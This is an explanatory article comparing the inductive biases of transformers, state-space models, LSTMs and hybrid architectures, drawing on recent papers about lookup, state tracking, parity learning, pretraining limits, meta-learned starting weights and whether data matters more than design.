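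How efficiently a model can look up an item depends on how it has to find it. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies tasks in which a model infers a hidden rule from examples but must find part of each example earlier in the sequence. When that part is always the same number of steps back, a convolution can fetch it efficiently. In one experiment, the smallest transformer that did well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2, a newer version of Mamba.

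When the model must find the item by its label, attention requires much less width. With R possible labels, the width a transformer needs grows only with log R, while a large class of state space models needs a width roughly proportional to R. In experiments that raised R from 8 to 128, the width transformers needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

### Following a sequence of swaps

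Recurrent networks have the advantage when a model must keep track of something that changes. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. If someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, the ball ends up in position 3. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 2. The effect of each swap depends on the earlier ones, so a model can't locate the ball just by finding a swap that involves it.

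A recurrent network can store the ball's position and apply the same rule at every swap, however many there are. Whether it can represent a swap depends on details of the design. Merrill and colleagues use layers that multiply the state by a matrix, which in simplified form is

I − ckkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a list of numbers with length 1, and c controls the size of the change. Let k be (1, −1)/√2 and let the state hold the numbers 5 and 9. With c = 2, the result is 9 and 5, which is a swap. With c = 1, the result is 7 and 7, and the network can no longer tell which number was where. Some widely used layers of this type limit c to at most 1. Mamba's update rule cannot handle the hardest problems of this kind either, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

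Under the same conjecture, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. It can handle a limited number by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pairing the results, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten such rounds, and a long enough sequence needs more rounds than the model's layers can perform. Writing down intermediate positions helps because the model can then read them back as input.

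Even for short sequences, the designs need different amounts of data. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this in more than 200,000 training runs of small transformers and recurrent networks. The table shows the smallest number of examples from which at least one of 15 runs learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The LSTM is an older recurrent design.

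| What the model learns to output | Up to 5 digits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | Not learned | Not learned |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Transformer, answer so far at each digit | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, answer so far at each digit | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A long sequence with an answer at every digit gives the LSTM many examples of one rule, so it needs fewer sequences as their length increases, while the transformer needs more.

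The LSTM did worse when models had to read the whole sequence before writing out the intermediate answers, because it then had to remember the input. In a harder version of the task, models added as many as 20 numbers and kept only the remainder after division by 5. The LSTM needed 68,100 examples in this format, and the transformer needed 1,700. When models instead gave an answer at each number, the LSTM needed 80 examples and the transformer needed 2 million.

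Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether learning one length helps with others. They added up the number of examples needed to learn each length separately, then divided the total by the number needed to learn all lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that learning the lengths together takes fewer examples. For transformers that wrote out intermediate answers after the input, the ratio was 0.28, so learning all lengths together took more than three times as many examples as learning them separately. The LSTM's ratio was well above 1 in the two formats shown in the table. High ratios also coincided with success on sequences longer than any in training.

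These were small models on artificial tasks, and a large transformer may have enough layers and data for the sequences it meets in practice.

### Mixing the two kinds of layer

Several developers now combine attention and recurrent layers in one model, including Alibaba in Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot in Kimi Linear. Some tasks need both kinds of layer. For example, a computer program may change a variable several times before using it to pick an item from a long list. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve a general version of this task that neither kind of layer can solve alone, again assuming the conjecture. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) reports that trained hybrids outperform models with only one kind of layer, including on inputs longer than those in training.

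Olmo Hybrid tests this at a more realistic scale, using a 7-billion-parameter model with largely the same training data and recipe as Olmo 3, but with recurrent layers making up three quarters of its layers. It reached Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. It was slightly worse at code and general questions after pretraining, but ahead in every main category after midtraining. The recurrent layers replaced attention layers that covered only a limited stretch of recent text, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if recurrent layers replaced full attention.

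*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines where the hybrid's advantage comes from. The hybrid's loss per token was 0.038 lower than the transformer's on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 lower on function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage almost disappeared where the text repeated an earlier phrase. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking people and their attributes, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. These differences match the theory well, although they come from a single pair of models.

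### Limits that survive pretraining

Pretraining on trillions of tokens might give a transformer abilities that small models trained on one task lack. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with lookup and copying tasks. For each task, theory predicts whether a transformer can learn a method that works on inputs of any length.

Pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were consistently better at finding the token after a given one than the token before it, although the two tasks should be equally easy according to the theory. The attention heads that look up the next token were also stronger than those that look up the previous one. Fine-tuning on the backward task strengthened the previous-token heads, and the difference in performance largely disappeared. The difference had come from the pretraining data, which presumably give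 a model more practice at continuing text than at working backwards.

Other weaknesses did match the theory. It predicts that models will struggle to extend copying to longer strings when tokens repeat, because a repeated token has more than one possible next token. When the pretrained models copied passages of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text, nearly all their mistakes began at repeated tokens. They copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning helped them choose the right continuation.

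The team then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on sequences of up to 100 tokens and tested it on sequences up to twice as long. Accuracy stayed perfect on every task that the theory predicted the model could do on longer inputs, and fell on every task that it predicted the model could not. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities without removing the architecture's limits. However, they tested longer inputs on only this one fairly small model, and they acknowledge that the limits may matter less for a model trained on very long texts.

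### Learned starting weights

A network's starting parameters are also part of its inductive bias. They are usually random, but meta-learning sets them by training the network on many related tasks, so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used meta-learning to train 430 small models of four designs: transformers, LSTMs, convolutional networks for images, and simple layered networks.

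In one task, the models learned a rule such as "red and not striped" from ten labelled pictures. The four designs reached 78% to 84% accuracy with random starting weights and 94% to 95% with learned ones. The design mattered more in recognising handwritten characters, where convolutional networks reached 95% and LSTMs only 26%, even with learned starting weights.

In a third task, the learned starting weights did not generalise to new functions. The networks practised arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a number from 1 to 20, then had to learn the same kind of function for divisors from 21 to 40. Every design had an average squared error below 0.3 on the familiar divisors and above 50 on the new ones. With 100 examples of each new function, the learned starting weights did worse than random ones after ten training steps. The LSTM had the lowest error on familiar divisors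 but the highest on new ones.

Learned starting weights can therefore make up for an unsuitable design on tasks like those in training, but they can also make a network worse at other tasks. Experiments by Arda and colleagues support the first point. Their transformers tended to treat all past examples equally, while Mamba-2 relied more on recent ones, even when the task called for the other pattern. Starting each network with weights that favoured the other pattern largely closed the performance gap. Both designs could represent either solution, but each learned one more easily.

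Pretraining also supplies starting weights for later training, so the same may be true of language models. But none of these networks was a language model, and pretraining covers a far wider range of tasks.

### Designs fitted to one kind of data

If each design makes some things easier to learn than others, the best design should depend on the data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, using more than 6,000 transformers of 40 to 120 million parameters. They changed only the activation functions, simple curves that a network applies to individual numbers between its other operations. They first trained two of these curves to suit one dataset, then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch with them.

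The curves carry only 128 numbers from one model to the next, but they improved results on all seven datasets of stories, encyclopaedia text, code and mathematics. Curves fitted to ordinary language also worked well on code, but those fitted to mathematics did worse than the standard curves on both language and code. Curves fitted to text with its tokens in random order worked very poorly, so the useful curves had captured more than token frequency.

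The standard transformer therefore seems to be a good compromise rather than the best design for each kind of text. Teney and colleagues do not know whether the gains would hold in much larger models, and they mostly measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well the models did practical tasks.

A more general account of inductive bias is that neural networks prefer simple solutions among those that fit the data. Merrill and colleagues argue for designs that can represent as many tasks as possible, and they expect this simplicity bias to keep such flexible networks from overfitting. But Teney and colleagues point out that most measures of simplicity are too coarse to distinguish one architecture from another. What counts as simple also depends on the network. Tracking whether a count is odd or even takes one bit of memory and one rule in a recurrent network, but a transformer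 has to learn to combine all the digits at once.

### Whether data matters more

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) gives perhaps the best evidence that data matters more than design. Researchers trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models of up to 420 million parameters on the same three collections of text, and examined how a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. Changing the pretraining data altered this relationship far more than anything else they tried, including switching between the two designs. Liu and colleagues compared 92 open models and also found that the make-up of the models' data mattered more than the details of their design.

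Two designs that follow the same line from one loss to another may still need very different amounts of text to reach a given point on it. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 trained on nearly the same data, but the hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss on web text.

An average loss can also hide a missing ability. The Mamba models, for example, predicted text better than Pythia but were worse at looking up numbers in a phone book. Li and Merrill suggest reporting the loss on repeated phrases separately from the loss on other text. In their trials with 1-billion-parameter models, this revealed a purely recurrent network's weakness at copying and added almost no work to testing.
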